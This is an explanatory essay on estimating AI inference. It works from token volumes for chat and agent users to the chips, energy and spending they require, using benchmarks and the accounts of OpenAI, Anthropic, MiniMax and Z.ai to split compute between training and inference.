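tokens = users × messages per user × tokens per message

The number of ChatGPT users is fairly well known. The table uses 26 messages per user a week as the middle value, with 20 as the low value and 40 as the high. The token values are assumptions. A short question in a new conversation, with its answer and the operator's standing instructions, might take 1,000 tokens. A question late in a long conversation, with a document, some web pages and hidden reasoning, might take 10,000 or many more, so 10,000 is a high value for the average.

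| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Messages per user per week | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| Tokens per message | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per 30-day month | 103 trillion | 401 trillion | 2,057 trillion |

The high estimate is 20 times the low one, and a factor of ten comes from the assumed number of tokens per message, so a more precise user count would hardly narrow the range. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 650 trillion a month. That is above the middle estimate for ChatGPT, although far fewer people use the API directly.

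### How a few users can outweigh the rest

The calculation above treats everyone as a chat user. Suppose instead that the 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex each run one agent task a week like the earlier coding example, which came to 2.4 million tokens with all the rereading. The other 1.165 billion people chat at the middle values:

Chat: 1.165 billion × 26 × 3,000 ≈ 91 trillion tokens a week

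Agents: 35 million × 1 × 2.4 million = 84 trillion tokens a week

If they each ran one task a week, 3 per cent of users would use nearly as many tokens as all the other users do by chatting. At five tasks a week, they would use more than four times as many.

However, most of those agent tokens are cached, and only 70,000 per task are new or output tokens. If 28 per cent of chat tokens are cached, as on OpenRouter, each agent user would need to run about 27 tasks a week for agent users as a group to match chat users in new and output tokens. An average office worker trying out an agent probably runs far fewer.

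Some people use agents far more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. At that ratio, someone who works a 40-hour week gets 240 hours of agent work. If each task took the agent an hour, 5 million such people would generate 84 trillion new and output tokens a week, compared with 65 trillion for all the chat users. Five million is 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Anthropic's staff are an extreme case, but developers elsewhere can buy the same tools. Agents also tend to run on larger models. Fifty-four per cent of Claude Code sessions used Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, compared with 10 per cent of conversations in the chat app and Cowork.

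User growth can therefore badly understate growth in tokens. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by a third between February and September 2026, from 900 million to 1.2 billion. Codex had 2 million weekly users early in the year, and Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 35 million by September. If every agent user ran two of the example tasks a week and chat habits stayed the same, total tokens would have more than tripled. New and output tokens would have grown by only 38 per cent, slightly more than the number of users, unless each agent user also ran more tasks.

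Subscription plans give some idea of how widely use can vary. OpenAI's $500 plan allows 25 times as much use as its Plus plan, according to ifeng's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Stories about extreme customers are weaker evidence. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. That figure is probably exaggerated, since it would be nearly a fifth of Anthropic's monthly revenue, which averaged about $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

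### The cost of relying on company studies

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which parts of their usage records to study. The economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) notes that many of the ChatGPT paper's authors work at OpenAI, which gave the team privileged access to the data, and credits them with describing their privacy safeguards in detail. Academic co-authors make careless errors less likely, but outside economists cannot draw a second sample, test how often the software mislabels messages, or check whether including business accounts would change the results.

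Neither study publishes average tokens per message or the share of tokens used by the heaviest 1 per cent of users, which someone estimating inference would need. Both studies focus on work and the economy. Privacy explains why companies can't release the conversations, but it is a weak reason to withhold averages over millions of people.

In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that studies published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. The groups still had to trust Anthropic's sampling and counting, and anyone who wants to repeat their work needs Anthropic to run it again.

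## Converting tokens into compute and energy

To estimate the number of chips from a token count, an estimator needs to know how much arithmetic each token takes and what fraction of the chips' rated speed is achieved. Both vary so much between models and services that the same token count can imply ten thousand chips or more than a million.

### The arithmetic behind one token

For each token, a language model multiplies each parameter in use by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter counts this as one multiplication and one addition.

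The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a fuller formula:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 2 × layers × attention width × context length

Layers are the successive stages of the calculation, attention width is the number of values that attention produces for each token in a layer, and context length is the number of tokens the model takes into account. Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters, 60 layers and an attention width of 8,000. The first term comes to 100 billion FLOP, and each token of context adds about 1 million FLOP. Attention therefore adds 1 per cent after 1,000 tokens and roughly doubles the total after 100,000.

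Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an essay on whether the supply of chips can keep up with demand for tokens, counts two attention calculations for each earlier token, one to judge its relevance and one to take in its content. By this count, attention doubles total compute after about 50,000 tokens. Estimates can safely leave out attention for short chats, but not for long agent sessions.

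Active parameters are those the model uses on a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model picks a few of them for each token. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Applying the rule to the total would overstate the arithmetic 33-fold. But the inactive parameters still take up memory, and when hundreds of users share the same chips, their tokens together use nearly all the experts.

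Developers of closed models seldom publish total or active parameter counts. Quilici and colleagues place Claude Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion total parameters. Even if they are right, the formula needs the number of active parameters, which can't be worked out from the total alone.

### Why writing takes more chip time than reading

Chips store a model's parameters in memory and have to move them to their arithmetic units to use them. When a model reads a prompt of 8,000 tokens, it processes them together, so the chip uses each parameter it fetches for thousands of tokens. The arithmetic units stay busy, and their speed limits how fast the model can read. When the model writes, each step produces one token per user, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for the next step. The arithmetic units are then idle much of the time while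 parameters arrive from memory.

Epoch AI gives the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read from memory in about 0.87 milliseconds. Generating a 1,000-token answer requires 1,000 such reads, which take about 0.87 seconds.

Batching, which means serving many users in the same step, spreads those 0.87 seconds across all of them. Each user adds only about half a millisecond, for fetching the stored calculations of their own conversation. With 100 users, the rack writes 100 answers in 0.92 seconds, or about 109,000 tokens per second. With 870 users, each waits 42 per cent longer, 1.3 seconds, but the rack writes six times as many tokens per second, about 670,000.

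Beyond about 870 users, the arithmetic units become the bottleneck, and adding more users only slows everyone down. Longer prompts lower this threshold because they need more arithmetic. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the threshold is about 130 users.

Providers can use the idle arithmetic units by processing one customer's prompt while generating answers for others, or by having a small model draft several tokens ahead for the large model to check in a single step. Epoch AI estimates that drafting triples generation speed but raises total throughput only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it does not speed up prompt processing. Two companies running the same model on the same chips can therefore achieve very different utilisation.

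### What caching saves

Caching a token avoids repeating the arithmetic on the parameters, but the chips still keep the token's stored calculations in memory and read them for every new token generated. In Epoch AI's example, the stored calculations for 8,500 tokens take about 280 megabytes. For an 88,000-token agent session, they would take nearly 3 gigabytes. With about 175 such sessions at once, reading the stored calculations would take as long as reading the whole model.

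Memory size therefore limits how much caching saves. Quilici and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on two Nvidia chips that differ mainly in memory, the B200 and the B300, which has 50 per cent more. With 384 agent sessions running, the B300 system had 91 per cent of the tokens it needed in its fastest memory. Even with about half as many sessions (196), the B200 system had only 73 per cent there and fetched most of the rest from slower memory.

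Poor routing can also lose most of the saving from caching. In a test of another model, MiniMax M3, the system sent some returning sessions to chips that did not hold their stored calculations, so it found only 28.8 per cent of its input in the cache when 96 per cent was possible. It processed 71.2 per cent of its input instead of 4 per cent, about 18 times as much.

### From tokens to chips

The number of chips is:

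chips = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (rated speed × utilisation)

One quadrillion tokens in a 30-day month is about 386 million tokens per second. With 50 billion active parameters, each token takes 10^11 operations if attention is small enough to ignore. An H100 at 20 per cent utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

386 million × 10^11 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.2) ≈ 96,000 H100-equivalents

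| Case | Active parameters | Utilisation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 billion | 40% | 9,600 |
| Middle | 50 billion | 20% | 96,000 |
| High | 200 billion | 5% | 1.5 million |

The high estimate is 160 times the low one, because the number of active parameters differs by a factor of 20 and utilisation by a factor of 8. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Processing one quadrillion tokens a month could occupy anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of a fleet that size.

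A token total alone therefore gives only a minimum for compute, and that minimum depends on the smallest model the company could plausibly be using. If a company says its service runs on models with at least 10 billion active parameters, 2,000 H100s could not process one quadrillion tokens a month, because they would have to run at about twice their rated speed. The total does not show whether inference takes up most of the company's chips. A doubling of tokens also does not imply a doubling of compute, since the company may have moved its users to a model half the size.

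The mix of tokens changes the estimate considerably. If 87 per cent of the quadrillion tokens were cached, as with agents on OpenRouter in September, only 130 trillion would need the full calculation, and the middle case would fall to about 12,500 H100-equivalents. That figure is too low for long sessions because it ignores attention and the memory that cached tokens occupy.

Calculating input and output separately also helps. Suppose nothing is cached, 90 per cent of the tokens are input processed at 40 per cent utilisation, and 10 per cent are output generated at 5 per cent utilisation. With 50 billion active parameters, the input needs about 43,000 H100-equivalents and the output about 39,000. Output is a tenth of the tokens but needs nearly half the chips, so an error in the output share can matter more than an error in the total number of tokens.

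### How benchmarks narrow the range

Benchmarks such as SemiAnalysis' public InferenceX measure how many tokens a chip produces with a particular model, which removes the need to guess utilisation. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request, at 75 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis also publishes results for 100 tokens per second. The table converts both into the number of chips needed for one quadrillion tokens a month, or 43 million output tokens per second assuming the same eight-to-one ratio of input to output.

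| Chip | Output per chip at 75 per user (tokens/s) | Chips needed | Output per chip at 100 per user (tokens/s) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 255 | 168,000 | 117 | 366,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 247 | 174,000 | 193 | 222,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 91 | 471,000 | 57 | 752,000 |

With the model and the mix of tokens fixed and the speed set at 75 tokens per second, the highest estimate is less than three times the lowest. Across speeds of 75 and 100 tokens per second, the factor is 4.5, compared with 160 before. The promised speed matters because a faster service has to put fewer users in each batch. Going from 75 to 100 tokens per second more than doubles the number of B200s needed but adds only 28 per cent to the number of B300s.

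The results also suggest that 20 per cent utilisation is optimistic for a fast service. A B200 generating 255 output tokens per second also processes about 2,040 input tokens per second. With 49 billion active parameters, that requires 2.2 × 10^14 operations per second. Nvidia rates the chip at about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so utilisation was 5 per cent. At 100 tokens per second per user, utilisation was a little over 2 per cent.

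Epoch AI's estimate is far more favourable. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5 and concluded that chips reach about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per step. After these corrections, a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6 would generate about 400,000 tokens per second, or 5,600 per chip. At that rate, one quadrillion tokens a month would need about 7,700 chips.

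That is 1/22 of the number of B200s in the table. Part of the difference is real, since Kimi K2.6 is a smaller model and Epoch AI requires only 35 tokens per second for each user. But the essay also reports that its theoretical model overestimates the test runs fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput, and that the largest Kimi tests used systems much smaller than a full rack. The 400,000 figure is therefore an extrapolation, better used as a limit on what a well-run service could achieve than as an estimate for an ordinary one.

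### How test conditions differ from real service

Most of the figures above come from fixed-length requests, each with a fresh prompt, whereas real agents send long, repetitive requests. For the AgentX benchmark, Quilici and colleagues replayed 393 recordings of SemiAnalysis's own staff using Claude Code, keeping the original timing but replacing the content to protect privacy. In the DeepSeek tests, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 input tokens, so an 8,000-token test represents that traffic poorly. However, the recordings come from a single firm and may not represent other kinds of agent work.

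The difference can bias an estimate in either direction. Epoch AI calculates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Most of this 40-fold drop occurs because each output token then comes with 16 times as much input. If input tokens are also counted, total throughput falls only to about a third. But the calculation assumes the chips process every prompt from scratch. Agents mostly reread cached text, so the 500 million figure probably understates how many agents the chips could serve.

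Systems can also reach high throughput in tests by making users wait. Some of the AgentX systems generated tokens quickly but were slow to begin each answer. According to Quilici and colleagues, most commercial services for agents begin answering 90% of requests within a limit that falls somewhere between 0.2 and 5 seconds. An estimator should ignore test results with much longer waits, unless the work can run overnight.

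The opposite problem is that test systems are always busy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes the benchmarking firm's test of coding agents, specifies that every simulated agent stays active for the whole test phase. Real demand varies over the day. If traffic at the busiest hour is twice the average, a company that has to meet the peak needs twice as many chips as the monthly total suggests, plus spares for breakdowns. It can use idle chips for research at night, in which case not all of its chips belong in an estimate of inference.

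Software updates can change the results within weeks. The MI355X roughly matched the B200 on one AgentX measure of performance relative to cost until 21 August 2026, when improvements to the B200's software put the B200 ahead. The B200 results in the table date from June, so they probably understate what the chip can do now.

Benchmarks also use open-weight models and public software, while the largest developers run their own. Much of these developers' inference runs on chips that public benchmarks long left out. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) report in *AWS Challenger* that Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's TPUs joined InferenceX only in November, and that both can match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of producing tokens. Coverage of agents is improving too. NVIDIA (2026) reported the same month that the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark now includes them.

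The best starting point for a current estimate is an agent benchmark for agent traffic and a fixed-length benchmark for chat, each run on the chips the company is known to use. The estimator can then add capacity for peaks in demand. A single utilisation figure will not suit both kinds of traffic because the balance between arithmetic and memory now varies substantially with the use, the model's design and the software, as *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues.

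### Why serving capacity grows faster than rated speed

H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so they can badly understate how much more work newer chips can serve. NVIDIA reports that in Artificial Analysis's test, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents per chip and an H200 ran 1.4, a 41-fold difference, although the GB300's rated 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times as high. NVIDIA has an interest in making its newer chip look good, and the test used a very large model, which suits the older chip badly. Quilici and colleagues likewise found that the H200 could not compete at high throughput because it has too little memory.

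Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index to account for such differences. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index on 9 November. The index compares chips on memory and communication with other chips, as well as arithmetic speed. Communication matters because a large model has to run across many chips, which exchange results at every step.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and estimates that inference capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore run about 77 per cent more agent work than a year earlier.

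Epoch AI's earlier essay estimated that inference capacity would grow about 3.4-fold a year. It put annual growth at 4.1-fold for memory speed and 3.4-fold for computing speed, and used the lower figure because the slower of the two would limit capacity in the long run. The index's estimate for agents is higher, at 4.6-fold a year, but the two estimates cover different sets of chips and measure capacity differently. The 4.6-fold figure should not be applied to short chats, which depend less on memory. It also describes what the chips could do, not how much they were used.

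### Energy per token

An estimate of energy use starts with the number of chips multiplied by the power each one needs. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the middle case for one quadrillion tokens a month needs about 108 megawatts, or 0.08 watt-hours per thousand tokens. The low case needs 11 megawatts (0.008 watt-hours per thousand tokens), and the high case needs 1.7 gigawatts (1.2 watt-hours per thousand tokens).

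The energy estimate carries all the uncertainty about model size and utilisation, plus a little more from the power per chip. Newer chips do more work per watt, and a chip still draws power while it waits for data from memory.

Direct measurement avoids these assumptions. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The researchers, all at Google, measured power at the machines' power supplies and included the supporting models that classify and rank prompts. They divided the energy used for each model by the number of prompts it served.

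The team also calculated the figure by a narrower method, closer to the one most benchmarks use. It covers only the AI chips in the 10% of data centres that use the least energy per prompt.

| Part of the energy | Full method (Wh) | Narrow method (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | – |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 | – |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | – |
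| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The full method leaves out training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google. Leaving out training is correct for an estimate of inference. The method also counts idle machines, which is an advantage because benchmarks omit them.

Published figures disagree in large part because researchers include different things. Elsworth and colleagues list estimates for a chatbot prompt ranging from about 0.3 watt-hours (Epoch AI) to nearly 7 (EcoLogits, a public calculator). Two measurements of the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differ sixfold. One benchmark runs a single request at a time to make its results comparable, so it captures none of the savings from batching. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025 but did not explain what the number covered.

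Google's figure cannot be converted into energy per token either, because the paper gives no average prompt length. The 0.24 watt-hours would be enough for about 3,100 tokens in the middle case above, about 31,000 in the low case, and fewer than 200 in the high case.

### Why a median prompt cannot give a fleet total

Google's median prompt is a poor guide to a total because, as with Anthropic's median conversation, a few very large prompts can outweigh the rest. Google's method is also unusual. The team ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt in that ranking, and reported that model's average. Long prompts to that model count, but models with a higher average have no effect on the result, however much energy they use.

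Suppose one model serves 70 per cent of prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each, a second serves 25 per cent at 1 watt-hour, and a third serves 5 per cent at 10 watt-hours. The median by Google's method is 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is 0.92. At a billion prompts a day, the median implies an average power of 10 megawatts and the mean implies 38. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median so that a small share of prompts, those with many tokens or on little-used models, would not distort the figure for a typical one. The median is therefore a good choice for describing a user's prompt, but an estimate of a fleet's total must include the energy used by that small share.

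Even the right mean would cover only text prompts in the Gemini apps, excluding images and video, summaries in Search, API customers and most agents. In NVIDIA's results, a megawatt supports 61,400 agents on GB300 chips, or about 16 watts for each. An agent that runs for an hour uses about 16 watt-hours, the same as 68 median Gemini prompts. On H200 chips, it would use about 385 watt-hours.

An estimate based on chat messages can miss most of a company's computing capacity, as a rough check on ChatGPT shows. If each message used Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours, the 2.6 billion messages people sent each day in mid-2025 would have needed an average of 37 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet had a capacity of 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later, so those messages would account for between 2 and 6 per cent of that capacity. The rest would have to be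 research, API customers, business accounts, image generation and spare capacity, unless the 0.34 figure leaves out a large part of the energy each message uses.

The Google figure is also out of date. Energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, from roughly 8 watt-hours, and Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. The median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, so moving most users to a smaller model can lower it sharply while the most demanding prompts use as much energy as before. The fall therefore doesn't show how Google's total energy use changed. Google could publish that total for the Gemini apps with little extra work, because the team's method starts by adding up each model's energy use.

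## Finding the training–inference split in company accounts

A developer's accounts record what it paid for computing power, so an estimator can use them without knowing how large the models are or how busy the chips were. Accounts also mostly sort costs by purpose, so the cost of running models for research normally goes under research. But companies can classify the same expense differently. Chip time spent answering free users' questions can appear as a direct cost of the product at one company and as marketing at another.

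### Which lines can hold compute

An income statement lists a company's revenue and costs for a period. Many technology companies divide their costs into four groups: cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of what the company sold; research and development; sales and marketing; and general and administrative costs, such as lawyers and offices. Anthropic instead reports a single line for compute and infrastructure.

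| Line | Compute it may contain | What else it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | Serving paying customers, sometimes free users too | Payment fees, support staff, revenue shared with partners |
| Research and development | Experiments, training runs, data generation, internal agents | Salaries, shares given to staff, purchased data |
| Sales and marketing | Serving free users, trial credits | Advertising, sales staff, cloud partners' commissions |
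| General and administrative | Office staff's own use of models | Nearly everything in the line |
| Compute and infrastructure | Research and serving together | Other equipment and hosting |

Inference is the compute in cost of revenue plus the compute in sales and marketing, while research compute comes from the research and development line. Published accounts rarely show how much of a line is compute, so estimators often start from the gross margin:

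inference cost = revenue × (1 − gross margin)

The formula works if the company's direct costs include the full cost of serving users and nothing else. Payment fees and support staff make the estimate a little too high. Free users can make it far too low if the company counts the cost of serving them as marketing, which leaves that cost out of the margin.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI derived its estimate for 2024 from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that September. According to those reports, OpenAI's costs for the year included $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. They also included $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years". To amortise a cost is to spread it over several years' accounts, so OpenAI must have spent more than $1 billion on this research. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the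 figure:

$3 billion + 2 × $1 billion = $5 billion of research compute

Research therefore took 74 per cent of a $6.8 billion total. The assumed schedule has little effect on this share, which would be 69 per cent with no spreading and 77 per cent with spreading over three years. Epoch AI combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them.

The documents were written before the end of the year, so their final-quarter figures are projections. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Inference at $1.8 billion would leave a plausible margin of about half, and $6.8 billion of compute would fit the widespread reports of heavy losses. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot, and so understates the total cost of inference on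 OpenAI's models.

### Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025

For Anthropic's 2025 figures, Epoch AI again relied on press reports, this time from December, when the year was nearly over. Anthropic's "optimistic" projection was $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies $9.7 billion of expenses. The same report put training at $4.1 billion and the gross margin at 40 per cent:

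$4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion of inference

The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else. Each percentage point of margin changes the inference figure by $45 million. The figure is also based on the assumption that Anthropic counted serving free users as a direct cost. If it did not, true inference spending was higher, and part of the remaining $2.9 billion was compute.

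Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, provide firmer numbers because they had to publish detailed accounts before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for all four cases in millions of dollars.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research compute | Inference | Research share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3,700 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 74% |
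| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

Z.ai's share is so high mainly because it had few sales. A company that spends $183 million on research and earns $27 million would have a research-heavy split even if it spent all its revenue on serving customers. Z.ai's accounts also exclude inference that customers run on their own machines with its open-weight models, since the customers pay for it. These two companies are therefore a poor guide to the split at a developer with billions in revenue, but they are useful for estimating how much research compute goes to the models a company releases.

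### How much research compute goes to final training runs

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is that final training runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion. It counted models released between early 2024 and early 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive. Epoch AI put its training cluster at between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, the run at between 90 and 165 days, and the rent at between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give:

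63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied the same method to MiniMax and Z.ai:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

This estimate uses a rated 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.2 million. With utilisation between 15 and 35 per cent and prices between $1.50 and $3, the cost would range from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

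Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent.

The denominators are uncertain too. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's research compute as $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI's other figure is $142 million for the last three of those quarters. Both could be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the remaining quarter. If it spent $30 million in that quarter, the final-run share would be about 19 per cent. Z.ai's figures imply that its spending rose more than fivefold, from $33 million in one half-year to $183 million in the next. They also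 cover only fees to outside suppliers, so they exclude research on Z.ai's own machines.

None of these corrections would raise final runs to more than half of research compute at any of the three companies. An outsider who estimated OpenAI's 2024 training spending from its released models alone would have missed nine tenths of the research spending. Final runs probably made up a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs and after failures. If final runs achieved twice the utilisation of other research, their 10 per cent of the spending would have bought about 18 per cent of the operations.

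Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders, which would raise their final-run share. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai does not. Data from three companies, with such wide margins of error, do not justify adjusting the share for how advanced a developer is.

### OpenAI's free users in 2025

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated OpenAI's inference spending for 2025 from a reported gross margin of 33 per cent on revenue of about $13.1 billion:

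$13.1 billion × (1 − 0.33) ≈ $8.8 billion

Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, gives a similar figure of $8.4 billion for 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. According to a press report that Sevilla and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of the 2025 total on serving paying users. That leaves around $4 billion for free users.

OpenAI's margin for 2025 was 33 per cent if serving free users counts as a direct cost and about 66 per cent if it does not. Anyone who assumed that the 66 per cent figure included free users would underestimate total inference by about half.

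Press reports disagree about OpenAI's sales and marketing spending in 2024. One put it at $300 million. A later one gave $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and described this as nearly double the total for 2024, which implies about $1 billion for 2024. Sevilla and colleagues think the later report included free users' compute and the earlier one did not. In March 2026, about five weeks after publishing their estimates, they removed free users' compute from marketing and raised their figure for inference.

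One estimate puts inference at 40 per cent of OpenAI's compute, while Epoch AI's data on chip users puts it at roughly half. With inference at $8.8 billion, the first share implies $13.2 billion of research compute and the second about $8.8 billion. OpenAI's leaked audited accounts make it possible to test both.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

In June 2026, the independent journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. They include what OpenAI paid Microsoft under each heading. The table is in billions of dollars.

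| Line | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | – |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |

The Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* confirmed some of these numbers through people familiar with the matter: revenue of about $13 billion and total spending of $34 billion, including about $19 billion for research and development and nearly $6 billion for sales and marketing. It gave no figure for cost of revenue, but subtracting these two expenses from total spending leaves about $9 billion for cost of revenue and administration together, which matches the sum of Zitron's figures for those two lines. The newspaper did not report the payments to Microsoft, so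 those rest on Zitron's account alone.

If the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development was for computing power, as Zitron believes, OpenAI spent at least roughly that much on research compute. The maximum is the whole $19.18 billion less the cost of research staff. Sevilla and colleagues report $6 billion of share awards in 2025, and their figures for headcount and pay imply about $1.5 billion of salaries and benefits. They assign 60 per cent of these staff costs, or about $4.5 billion, to research, which leaves at most about $14.7 billion for research compute.

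Inference is harder to isolate. Cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, $1.3 billion less than the estimate from the 33 per cent margin. It may also include more than compute. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, or $2.6 billion for the year, and Sevilla and colleagues note that this would be a cost of revenue under standard accounting. Adding the $2.6 billion to the $4.5 billion for serving paying users gives $7.1 billion, close to the audited cost of revenue. The cost of serving free users would then be in sales and marketing.

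The payments to Microsoft are evidence against that reading. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, calculates that Microsoft received 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue but only 9 per cent of its sales and marketing spending. If sales and marketing included $4 billion of compute for free users, other suppliers must have provided at least $3.5 billion of it. That would be odd, because OpenAI bought most of its other serving capacity from Microsoft. The table shows the training–inference split under four readings, using the low and high figures for research compute.

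| What counts as inference | Inference ($ billion) | Inference share if research is $10.6 billion | Inference share if research is $14.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue less Microsoft's share | 4.9 | 32% | 25% |
| All cost of revenue | 7.5 | 41% | 34% |
| Revenue less the reported 33% margin | 8.8 | 45% | 37% |
| All cost of revenue, sales and marketing | 13.2 | 55% | 47% |

The lowest estimate leaves out most free users, and the highest counts all advertising and sales salaries as computing costs. The middle two put inference at between 34 and 45 per cent, which is closer to Sevilla and colleagues' 40 per cent than to an even split. "Roughly half" is still defensible if it refers to computing power rather than spending, since a dollar spent on research and a dollar spent on inference may buy different numbers of chips.

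### Zitron's earlier documents

Zitron's earlier *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* gave much higher figures for inference spending on Microsoft's Azure cloud alone: $3.77 billion in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Spending in the first half of 2025 came to $5.02 billion, twice the cost of revenue that the press had reported for the same months.

Those documents are hard to reconcile with the audited accounts. They put inference spending at $8.67 billion over nine months, but the accounts show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.57 billion in all of 2025 under cost of revenue and sales and marketing combined. The higher figure may include every run of a model, including data generation and reinforcement learning, whose cost the auditors would put under research. Or it may be based on prices before credits or discounts. Until the cause is known, the $8.67 billion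 is not a reliable estimate of the cost of serving users.

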